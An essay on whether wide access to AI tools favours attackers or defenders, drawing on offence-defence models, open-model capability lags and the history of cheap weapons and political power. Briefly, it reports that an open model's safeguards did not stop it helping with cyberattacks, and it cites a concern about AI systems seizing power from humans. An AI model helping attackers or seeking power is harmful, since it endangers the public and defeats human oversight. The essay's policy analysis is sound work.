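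Sotos put *E* at about two when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Advocates of distribution have a partial answer, because two leaders who each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ending civilisation would be as dangerous as 20,000 scientists who each had a one-in-ten-million chance. A small number of holders is safe only if each of them is very unlikely to act. But the risks add up, so giving the scientists the means as well would double the danger unless it also restrained the leaders.

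The survival times are only as reliable as the value of *P*, for which Sotos had no data. He also assumed that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilisation. Critics could object that defenders would find a remedy long before 700 years had passed. Sotos answered that new methods of attack could keep replacing old ones, each needing its own remedy, and that a remedy has to reach people in time, perhaps in billions of doses. That is a reason to expect some vulnerable periods, but it doesn't establish that civilisation would be continuously vulnerable for centuries.

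### Counting the defenders

More people with access can also mean more defenders. How much they help depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this question for public goods, which are benefits that a whole community shares, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Contributions usually add up, but he described two other cases. Under a best-shot rule, the largest single contribution determines how much everyone benefits, while under a weakest-link rule the smallest one does.

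Finding a software flaw is close to best-shot protection, because one person can find it and write a repair that serves every user. Here the formula for attackers helps defenders. If 100,000 people examine a program and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%.

Installing the repair can be a weakest-link problem. If each of 500 connected hospitals has a 99% chance of installing it in time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. On average, five hospitals remain open to attack. Giving better tools to the other 495 does not protect those five, and if an intruder can move between hospitals' networks, the hospitals that installed the repair are harmed too.

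In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied Hirshleifer's distinction to computer systems whose users differ in how burdensome they find security. When security depends on the users' combined effort, the system becomes more reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can protect it easily. When security depends on whoever makes the least effort, more users make the system less reliable, because one of them is more likely to find protection too burdensome.

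Even where numbers should help, people may leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that a community's shortfall in voluntary effort is worse under the best-shot rule than under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in laboratory experiments, where participants let others do the work most often when one person's effort was enough for everyone. Even if a hundred thousand people have the tools to find a flaw, many may therefore not look for it. Efficient best-shot protection needs only the people who can provide it most easily, so equipping skilled defenders might be enough. The argument for equipping everyone is that nobody knows in advance who will find the flaw.

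The weakest-link rule can also make defence look harder than it is. Hirshleifer illustrated it with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and everyone is flooded if the sea rises over the lowest stretch. Brooks objected in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a cautious inhabitant can build a dyke round his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, one of them can wall all four sides of his plot instead of just the three that face the sea, and he then no longer depends on his neighbour. A hospital can do something similar by isolating its network and keeping backups offline. The weakest link endangers everyone only where containing a failure is impossible or too expensive.

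A benign majority therefore helps most when one defender's success can protect everyone, the protection reaches people quickly, and the people it misses do not endanger the rest. Even then, if access grows a hundredfold and the share of attackers stays the same, the defenders must cut *s* to a hundredth of its old value to keep the danger the same.

### Attackers who copy one another, and police who learn

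The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other, which is often wrong. Suppose a method of attack works either for everyone or for no one, and there is a 10% chance that it works. A hundred attempts then have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, whereas the formula gives a near certainty. The formula also overstates the danger when a single repair could block the method everywhere. It is more accurate when attackers use many different methods, or when success depends on each attacker's skill and luck.

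People's motives can also rise and fall together. For example, people might be ten times as likely as usual to attempt an attack in one year out of ten, and never attempt one in the other nine. With a million holders and *s* at one in ten, the average yearly chance of at least one success is then about 6.3% instead of 9.5%, because the successes bunch together. This is better if a single attack would be fatal, but worse if hospitals could cope with one attack but not with three at once. Bostrom expects this kind of bunching, since after one attack everybody would know it could be done.

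Better defences may discourage people from trying. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, each weighs the cost of effort against what success is worth to them, and the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. A thief will probably do something else if break-ins no longer pay, so *p* falls along with *s*. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not mind dying is much harder to discourage.

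Police learn too, but wide access makes it harder for them to find attackers. If 100 of a hundred million people with access were planning an attack, a screening system that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would still produce about a million false alarms.

### Can billions of holders balance one another?

David Wroe, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that universal access would produce the balance that Zuckerberg expects. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he wrote that Cold War strategists spent whole careers looking for a stable nuclear strategy when there were essentially two players. With 8.3 billion players, he argued, a stable balance is "far from assured". He also noted that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his strategy, and asked how far anyone could rely on the strategy for other uses if the most dangerous one needed an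 exemption.

The comparison with the Cold War overstates the problem in one respect. A strategist does not have to predict the moves of most of the 8.3 billion people, because very few people both want mass harm and can carry it out. In *Existential Terrorism*, Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023) thought it almost certain that at least a handful of people want to exterminate humanity, but found that their ambition had always far exceeded their capability. An attack on that scale is much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share the motive. Few ideologies could supply that motive, which helps the police work out whom to watch. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged terrorists extremely unlikely to destroy humanity or civilisation in the near to medium term. Their threshold was much higher than Bostrom's, so the estimate does not rule out attacks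 that kill millions.

This reassurance depends on skill staying rare. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, fewer than one person among eight billion has both. If a tool gives the skill to one person in ten, the number rises to about 800. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that AI could have this effect. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he feared that a "disturbed loner" without the discipline or skill to kill many people would gain the abilities of a virologist with a doctorate. Such a tool could also replace accomplices, so an attacker would not need to recruit people who might talk to the police. Whether current models help unskilled people that much is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between writing malicious software and growing a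 virus.

Wroe also feared a period of serious damage, from cyberattacks and other causes, before defenders caught up, and he favoured a cautious release that would let them keep pace. By the formula, even a short period could matter. Suppose a hundred million people receive a tool on the same day, with *p* at one in a million per year and *s* at one in ten, and defenders take one month to make every further attack impossible. The chance that at least one attack succeeds in that month is about 57%.

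## When everyone's tools improve together, does attack or defence gain?

Wroe fears a damaging period before defenders catch up, which assumes that better tools for everyone help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found this pattern in simple models of two very different attacks, an army breaking through a border and a hacker searching for flaws in software. They called it offensive-then-defensive scaling.

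### What changes when both sides invest more

The models rely on a contest success function, a tool economists use to study conflict. The function, *F*(*A*, *D*), gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Success can be measured in territory captured or flaws found, and investment in dollars, soldiers or hours of work.

A single ratio of attack cost to defence cost can mislead because the ratio may change as the defender spends more. If it takes $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, $6 million may not be enough to overcome one that cost $2 million. Suppose the defence is a wall, and $1 million pays for half the border. Attackers can walk round the end until a second million closes the gap, so the second million adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly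 because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

They therefore fixed the ratio between the two sides' investments, for instance at one to one, and asked how the attacker's success changes as both investments grow. In their invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly along the border. The attacker masses its army at a few points, though only so many soldiers can usefully fit at each. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses *B* soldiers for every defender it meets. If *a* attackers meet *d* defenders at some point, *a* − *Bd* attackers break through, or none if that number is negative.

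The paper's example has ten points and sets *B* at 2. One unit here means the largest force that fits at one point, and the two armies are always equal in size. If each has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole army to one point, loses two tenths of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, the attacker can fill two points and gets 1.2 units through. With three units each, it again gets 1.2 through, and with four, only 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force that fits there, so nobody gets through.

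Small armies leave gaps, and the attacker can choose which gap to use. As both armies grow, the attacker at first has more soldiers to send through. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers to hold every point. Since defenders win when both sides are equally concentrated, the attacker can then no longer break through.

The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every stretch of border as identical. Garfinkel and Dafoe reported that the pattern held under more realistic assumptions, and a much more detailed model of ground combat, published by Biddle and colleagues in 1991, also produced it. The same forces affected the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, so the Germans had to guard many beaches thinly. If both armies had been far larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible beach, but the Allies could not have made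 full use of their extra soldiers because parts of the landing area were already congested.

### A program with 100 flaws

In the software model, the attacker wants flaws that the defender has missed, because the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, and the two searches are unrelated, the attacker can expect to have

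*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. This is the number the attacker found, multiplied by the share the defender missed.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *q*. On average, the attacker finds 100*q*(1 − *q*) flaws that the defender misses. The table shows how this number changes as *q* rises from 0.1, either for both sides or for one side while the other stays at 0.1.

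| Chance of finding each flaw | Both sides improve | Only the attacker improves | Only the defender improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 89 | 0.1 |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the defender's ten discoveries remove only one of the attacker's ten. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that defensive searches therefore do little to stop attackers. The top row supports his argument, but it fails once defenders can find most of the flaws.

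The table gives some support to each side of the dispute about access. If attackers have a tool that finds 90% of flaws, a defender without it faces 81 usable flaws, and giving the defender the same tool cuts that to 9. This supports the July letter's claim that defenders need comparable models. But the defender is much better off still if attackers don't have the tool, because then there is only one usable flaw.

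Widening access can produce the same rise and fall even if nobody's tools improve. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each searcher has a 10% chance of finding any given one, and the defenders share what they find. With one searcher on each side, the attacker has an average of 9 usable flaws. With ten on each side, the attackers have about 23 between them, and with fifty, about half a flaw. But if ten attackers search and only one of the ten defenders does, the attackers have about 59.

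All these figures assume that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that automated tools might lead everyone to the same flaws, which would favour the defender, and for this reason they judged the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. If both sides ran the same model and it always found the same 50 flaws, the defender could repair all 50 and leave the attacker with none. This supports equal access to AI, although access only helps people who run the model and act on the results. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, has suggested that such tools will eventually make it feasible to find and repair every flaw in a program.

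### Where the pattern breaks down

In the software model, programmers add no new flaws during the search, but real programs keep changing. If both sides find 90% of flaws and each monthly update brings 100 new ones, attackers gain about nine usable flaws a month indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced them. Developers can help by finding and removing flaws before they publish their code, because attackers never see those flaws.

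The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to write the repair and every user has to install it. With both sides at 0.9, a hospital that installs every repair faces 9 usable flaws, while one that installs none faces all 90 that the attacker knows. Even for a careful hospital, the number of flaws is an imperfect measure of danger, since an attacker may need only one to get in.

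Defenders can't fix some weaknesses even when they know about them. In that case, the number of weaknesses an attacker can use is 100*q*, which rises from 10 to 50 to 90 as tools improve and never falls. Whether biological threats are like this depends on how quickly vaccines and other protections can work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

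- The defender can stop an attack at any point that it covers fully.
- With enough investment, it can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of getting past both. If an attacker fires 10 missiles, an average of 0.4 get through. If it fires 100, an average of four get through, so the ship is much more likely to sink even though it still fires two interceptors at each missile. To reverse the trend, the defender would have to surround the ship with a wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive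 drones might manage this better because they can hover and coordinate, but they were far from certain.

These forecasts are about having more of something that already exists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cautioned that a new kind of weapon is harder to predict, because armies learn how to use it partly by trial and error. AI may bring both kinds of change. Their analysis applies to a model that finds a thousand times as many familiar flaws, but not to one that invents a new way to attack.

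### Why defenders need a head start

"Defence must outpace offence" sounds like a comparison of speeds, but defenders don't have to improve faster than attackers every year. They have to finish protecting people against each new capability before attackers can use it. This makes the condition one of time:

head start > time to find the weaknesses + time to prepare repairs + time to install them.

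The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. It needs to be at least as long as the time defenders take for hardening, the work of making systems harder to attack. If defenders get a tool four months before attackers and hardening takes three months, they finish before attackers get the tool. If hardening takes nine months, attackers have five months to use the tool before defenders finish. In the earlier example of a hundred million people who receive a tool on the same day, five months of exposure would make at least one successful attack about 98% likely.

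The condition can hold for one defender and fail for another, because some defenders install repairs within days and others take years. If a threat has no repair, the condition fails however long the head start is, and delaying access can only postpone the danger.

### Who gets a capability first

Defenders would have no head start if everyone got new capabilities at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why everyone usually doesn't. The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. For example, training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

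When training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given standard (the access effect), and a developer with a given budget can train a better model than before (the performance effect). Suppose a capability requires a model that costs $1 billion to train, and the cost halves every year. A company with $1 billion can have the capability now, a company with $125 million can have it in three years, and a group with $1 million can have it in about ten. By the time the second company catches up, the first can spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $8 billion at the start, so it is still ahead even though the capability has spread.

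Leading AI developers can widen their lead by spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But others can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain. If a leader publishes a model's weights, others can also use the model without paying to train it.

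The access effect supports the hope that AI will spread power, but the performance effect limits how far power will spread. Pilz and colleagues give law as an example of a field where a slightly better model may bring a disproportionate reward, because the aim is to beat an opponent. In Zuckerberg's courtroom example, cheap superintelligent lawyers would help a poor litigant who now has no lawyer, but a rich opponent might still win more often by hiring a slightly better one.

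The leaders' advantage helps security because they can look for vulnerabilities before weaker models find them. Even when performance has reached a ceiling, leaders may still be able to defend people by running many more copies of a model than attackers can afford. But *Increased Compute Efficiency* warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. It also notes that some dangerous capabilities could first appear in small specialised models, which many people can afford to train, and that developers may fail to notice what their own models can do. In either case, defenders would get no head start from the leaders.

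### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, bases an approach to misuse on this delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agreed that one attack could be catastrophic, but thought that lasting restriction was the wrong goal. A rule for the most advanced models covers a few very expensive projects, while a rule for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every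 year as costs fall. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

Preparation during the buffer can go well beyond using AI against AI. Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" in a similar sense, to mean reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Such work either helps meet the condition on time, by speeding up hardening, or limits the damage when hardening comes too late.

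Lengthening the buffer also helps. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts earlier. By spring 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She accepted that it might be too short if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique brought a sudden, large improvement in hacking to models that people had already downloaded.

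### How far behind are open models?

The delay between closed and open models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, from three months and 7 points (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

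In computer security the gap was longer but shrinking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported in July 2026 that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

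Kimi K3 appeared later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before Moonshot published its weights and found that it performed significantly below the latest closed models on hacking tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2, though, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A model can therefore be close to the best in general but well behind at hacking, the skill that matters most for security.

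These lags cover only capabilities that open models have already matched, so they do not show when open models will match today's best closed models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026), who developed one tracker, calculated that GLM-5.2 had equalled a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to close that gap.

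Some defenders also get less than four months from a four-month lag. A software company that gets access to a closed model one month after its release has three months left, and a clinic that never hears of the model has none. Attackers may not wait for open models, since they can steal a closed model's weights or get round its safeguards. A developer can lengthen defenders' head start by letting them use a model before its public release. If the lag is about four to seven months, hardening that takes a year will come too late unless somebody delays the release or starts work earlier.

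### Has the balance ever really changed?

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks that history counts against the fear that better technology will favour attackers. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. People then, told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM could produce, would probably have expected hackers to overwhelm everyone else. Cyberattacks are a persistent nuisance, but they have not destroyed the internet economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of the world's population, vary greatly from year to year but show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

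Tabarrok suggested that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier doesn't necessarily favour one side. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence that it differs from every earlier technology.

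His evidence counts against predictions that better technology soon leaves everybody defenceless, but it is weaker evidence that the balance stays still. In the 100-flaw illustration, attackers have 9 usable flaws when both sides find 10% of them and 9 again when both find 90%, but the number rises to 25 in between. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would miss that rise and fall.

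War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, pointed out that the balance has clearly shifted at times, for example when cannons made castles much less useful. Cullen O'Keefe observed in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that an advantage for defence can even raise the death toll by prolonging a war. O'Keefe was mainly concerned with AI systems that might seize power from humans, but his argument about conquest applies more generally. Stronger neighbours have conquered many peoples during a temporary advantage, and those peoples were not restored when defence later recovered.

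Another commenter, Wei Dai, noted that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. This is a serious problem for Tabarrok's explanation, which fits states and professional criminals much better than the few people who worry Bostrom. The historical record is also weak evidence about such people if, until recently, almost none of them had the means. The writer Gwern similarly argued that only a few governments have been able to consider building the most extreme nuclear weapons, so the fact that nobody has used one is not much evidence that they are harmless.

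The reply that bears most directly on AI came from a commenter called finm, who thought that faster tools could favour attackers even when both sides have them, if part of defence takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose defenders need 10 days to find and repair a flaw and another 20 to get the repair installed everywhere, while attackers need 40 days to find the flaw and build an attack. The defenders finish with 10 days to spare. If both sides then get tools that work ten times as fast, the attackers need only 4 days. The defenders can repair the flaw in one day, but installation depends on people and still takes 20, so they finish 17 days too late. Finm was not sure that AI would work this way. If it also automated installation, the defenders might need only 3 days and would again finish first.

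Finm also suggested that stronger technology may make gains and losses larger without changing the average. A society can usually recover from a bad year, but some losses are permanent in a way that no gain is. O'Keefe saw a hint of this in Tabarrok's own graph, where the worst wars become deadlier after 1600 although the average shows no trend. One reader replied that wars may simply have come to involve more of the world at once. Even if the average stays the same, larger swings make an unrecoverable loss more likely, and defenders who catch up afterwards can't undo it.

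## Did cheap weapons spread political power, from muskets to drones?

Death tolls don't measure how widely power is spread. A country whose army crushes every protest within an hour may lose fewer people than one where rebels hold out for years, but its power isn't necessarily spread more widely. Zuckerberg's case for wide access is partly about the spread of power, since he expects people with capable AI to counterbalance governments and businesses as well as criminals. Writers have made similar claims about weapons since antiquity, and economists and political scientists have tested some of them.

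### Orwell's rule and Andreski's

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that an age tends to be despotic when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

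Orwell thought the great age of democracy and national independence was the age of the musket and the rifle. The flintlock musket, which lit its powder with a spark from a flint, was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere. He thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle, which a soldier loads from the rear of the barrel, was more complex, but it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgarians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Orwell believed every later development had helped states against individuals and industrial countries against the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

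Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. He also thought that a simple weapon helps the weak only while the strong have no way to stop it.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski instead linked weapons to political power through the share of the population that an army needs. According to Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, he argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, which pushed governments to extend political rights. In his account, this pressure weakened when tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete. Orwell's argument depends on rulers fearing what armed people could do to them, whereas Andreski's depends on rulers needing people's service, so it applies even if the government owns every rifle.

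The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Hariri and Wingender note that Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy. A war galley was expensive, so by Orwell's rule it should concentrate power, as the battleship does. But it couldn't move without a large crew of rowers, so by Andreski's reasoning the rowers had some power over the city.

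Orwell's phrase "cheap and simple" also combines several properties that need not go together. A low price lets more people buy a weapon, but they may still be unable to use it. A longbow is cheap, but a good archer needs years of practice, while a recruit can learn to load and fire a musket in weeks. If an army needs large numbers of soldiers, ordinary people gain leverage because they can refuse to serve. And a government that controls the factories, the ammunition or the ports can keep even a cheap weapon from its opponents. The musket of the 1770s was cheap, easy to learn, useful in large numbers and hard to monopolise, so we can't tell from the revolutions of that period which of these properties mattered.

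### Kings and governments bought the same weapons

Gunpowder armed kings as well as commoners. The sociologist Michael Mann observed that early artillery made the medieval castle obsolete, which strengthened the crown against the feudal nobility. The historian William McNeill made the same argument about Japan and the Safavid Empire in Persia. Behind thick walls, a noble could defy a king who had many more soldiers. Siege guns took that protection away, and a king could afford more of them than a noble. Although the nobles were hardly champions of the common people, they had limited the crown's power.

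Governments can buy cheap weapons too. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, which could fire three to five times as fast as the older muzzle-loaders and let soldiers reload lying down. By 1870 all but a few states had adopted it. Russia chose a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million of them within five years, enough for all its soldiers.

Governments can often adopt a technology faster than private users because one organisation decides for everyone. The British navy began covering the hulls of its largest ships with copper in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786. Merchants were free to buy the same copper, but only 3% of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it in 1786, and only 18% had it by 1816, according to the histories that Hariri and Wingender cite. So even when everyone has access to a technology, some may adopt it much faster than others,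 and the best-organised user may be the state.

### What made mass armies possible

If Andreski was right, power should have spread when armies needed the largest share of the population. To find out when that was, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected 443 observations on the forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, each covering one country in one year of war (*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, 2012).

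| Century | Average size of forces in war | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until 1900 they grew roughly in line with population. The great powers did not send a larger share of their people to war in the age Orwell thought most democratic than they had before.

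Onorato and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of feeding an army. Before railways, soldiers could walk to the battlefield but had to live off the land there, and an army that stayed in one place soon ate everything nearby. Napoleon's famously fast armies kept moving partly because they would otherwise have starved. Railways could carry food, ammunition and reinforcements for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. States could then mobilise as much as 10% of their people.

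To test the explanation, they compared each country with itself before and after three dates. The first was 1789, because many scholars credit the French Revolution and its idea of a "nation in arms" with creating the mass army. Neither the size of armies nor the share of people serving changed significantly after that date. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, armies were about two million larger on average and the share serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles and other precise long-range weapons were becoming practical, the share fell back to about its level before 1859.

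Dates alone are weak evidence, because much else changed after 1859. The two world wars account for most of the jump, and they had many causes besides railways. Onorato and colleagues therefore compared countries by the length of their railways as well. Countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and once the comparison included track and cruise missiles, the dates no longer made a significant difference. The result could still be misleading if governments that planned large armies built more track for them. Earlier research on 1860–1912 suggests that, with a few exceptions, governments that expected war did not build more railways, though they tended to nationalise them and influence where the lines went. No comparable evidence exists for cruise missiles, and the great powers have fought few wars since 1970, so the argument about cruise missiles is less certain.

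These findings fit Andreski's theory better than Orwell's, though they change its first step. Cheap muskets were common for more than a century without producing armies of millions. Ordinary men became indispensable in such numbers only with railway networks, which were neither cheap nor simple and which governments often took over. Nationalism seems to have mattered too, but mainly in combination with railways. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of national feeling and found that higher literacy went with greater mobilisation where there were also railways.

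Andreski then argues that people who serve gain political rights. A handful of countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War. Mass warfare also coincided with higher taxes on the rich and a sharp fall in the richest people's share of income. But Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, about three decades before it had an elected parliament, and Communist China introduced it in 1953. Onorato and colleagues suggest that mobilising everyone requires giving those who fight the same standing as other citizens, but not necessarily democracy. In the 1940s the Chinese Communists' soldiers fought after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges, but they gained no power to vote the party out. An army's need for people gives them a chance to bargain, but a ruler can offer land or equal status instead of the vote, or punish those who refuse to serve.

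### Better weapons and fewer democracies

Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested more directly whether rulers with better weapons are harder to remove. They recorded when every independent country between 1820 and 2010 acquired each of 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to modern tanks, jet fighters and combat helicopters, and examined whether autocracies with more advanced weapons were less likely to become democracies.

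They were. The yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the autocracies with the most advanced weapons than in those with the least advanced, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. Small yearly differences accumulate. If one autocracy had a 2% chance of democratising each year and another had a 0.7% chance, the first would have about a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years and the second about 19%. (The 2% is an invented starting point.)

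The proposed mechanism is repression. Popular uprisings contributed to about two thirds of the successful transitions in the period, and governments crushed many other uprisings. A skilled soldier of the early nineteenth century could fire a musket two or three times a minute and hit a target at 75 metres at best. During the Arab Spring of 2011, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters. Each soldier can now hold back many more people, so a ruler needs fewer soldiers.

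A simple comparison of countries could mislead, because rulers may buy weapons when they expect a revolt. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from other countries' weapons, giving more weight to nearby countries. This method works only if other countries' weapons affect a country's chance of becoming a democracy solely through that country's own weapons. If weapons in nearby countries also coincided with war or changes in trade, for example, those might be the real cause of a move to democracy.

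In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (2023), Sen, Maitra and Cameron replicated the analysis and largely confirmed its main result. The result held when they gave newer weapons more weight, and when they left out any one country, decade or region. They were less sure about the method's central assumption. When they randomly shuffled the predicted weapons 1,000 times, only one shuffle produced a link with national income as strong as the one in the real data, and only 21 produced as strong a link with wars between states. This suggests that the prediction may reflect wealth and war as well as weapons, although they had to use a simplified test because computing time was limited. The association looks solid, but the estimate of how much of it weapons cause is less certain.

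The study also tests only part of Orwell's rule. It counts governments' weapons but not their subjects', so it can't show what would have happened if the protesters had also been armed. It counts the muskets and rifles that Orwell called democratic as part of a ruler's strength, which is reasonable because an army can use rifles for repression whatever they cost.

In Western Europe, weapons and the economy developed together. A state that wanted to fight had to tax its people, who often demanded the vote in return. Weapons have since spread across the world faster than economic development has. Some of the poorest countries are, by some measures, less developed than Western Europe was two centuries ago, yet they have weapons only a few decades old. Their rulers can buy the means of repression without first creating a large class of taxpayers to bargain with.

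So the spread of modern weapons has made governments more equal to one another while making many of them stronger against their own people. Whether the spread of a technology also spreads power depends on who gets it. Dozens of new holders may all be governments, companies or armies, and the people under them may have less power than before.

### The first to have a weapon

Weapons rarely reach everyone at once. Only Prussia and a few of its allies had the Prussian breech-loading rifle when it helped the Prussian army defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Other governments saw the results and bought similar rifles within a few years, which ended Prussia's advantage in rifles but didn't reverse the outcome of the two wars.

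Countries catch up faster when they feel threatened. Hariri and Wingender compared how long countries took to adopt each weapon after its first use anywhere. Allowing for lasting differences between countries, they found that a country at war in the first ten years adopted the weapon about two and a half years sooner, and a country with a neighbour that had adopted it in that time did so about three years sooner. This is what we would expect from Jervis's security dilemma.

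If rivals can catch up quickly and affordably, most of the danger comes before they do. Those who survive that period regain their security, but not what they lost. In West Africa, by contrast, many historians think catching up itself became a source of violence.

### The gun-slave cycle

European traders began selling firearms to West Africans in large numbers in the late seventeenth century. The matchlock musket worked badly in the tropics, and the Catholic Church forbade its sale to non-Christians. Protestant traders, first the Dutch and then the English, ignored the ban, and by the 1680s the more reliable flintlock was replacing the matchlock. Britain's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 guns a year to Africa in the early 1680s. By one estimate, the British were shipping 150,000 to 200,000 a year by the end of the eighteenth century, and Europeans as a whole 300,000 to 400,000.

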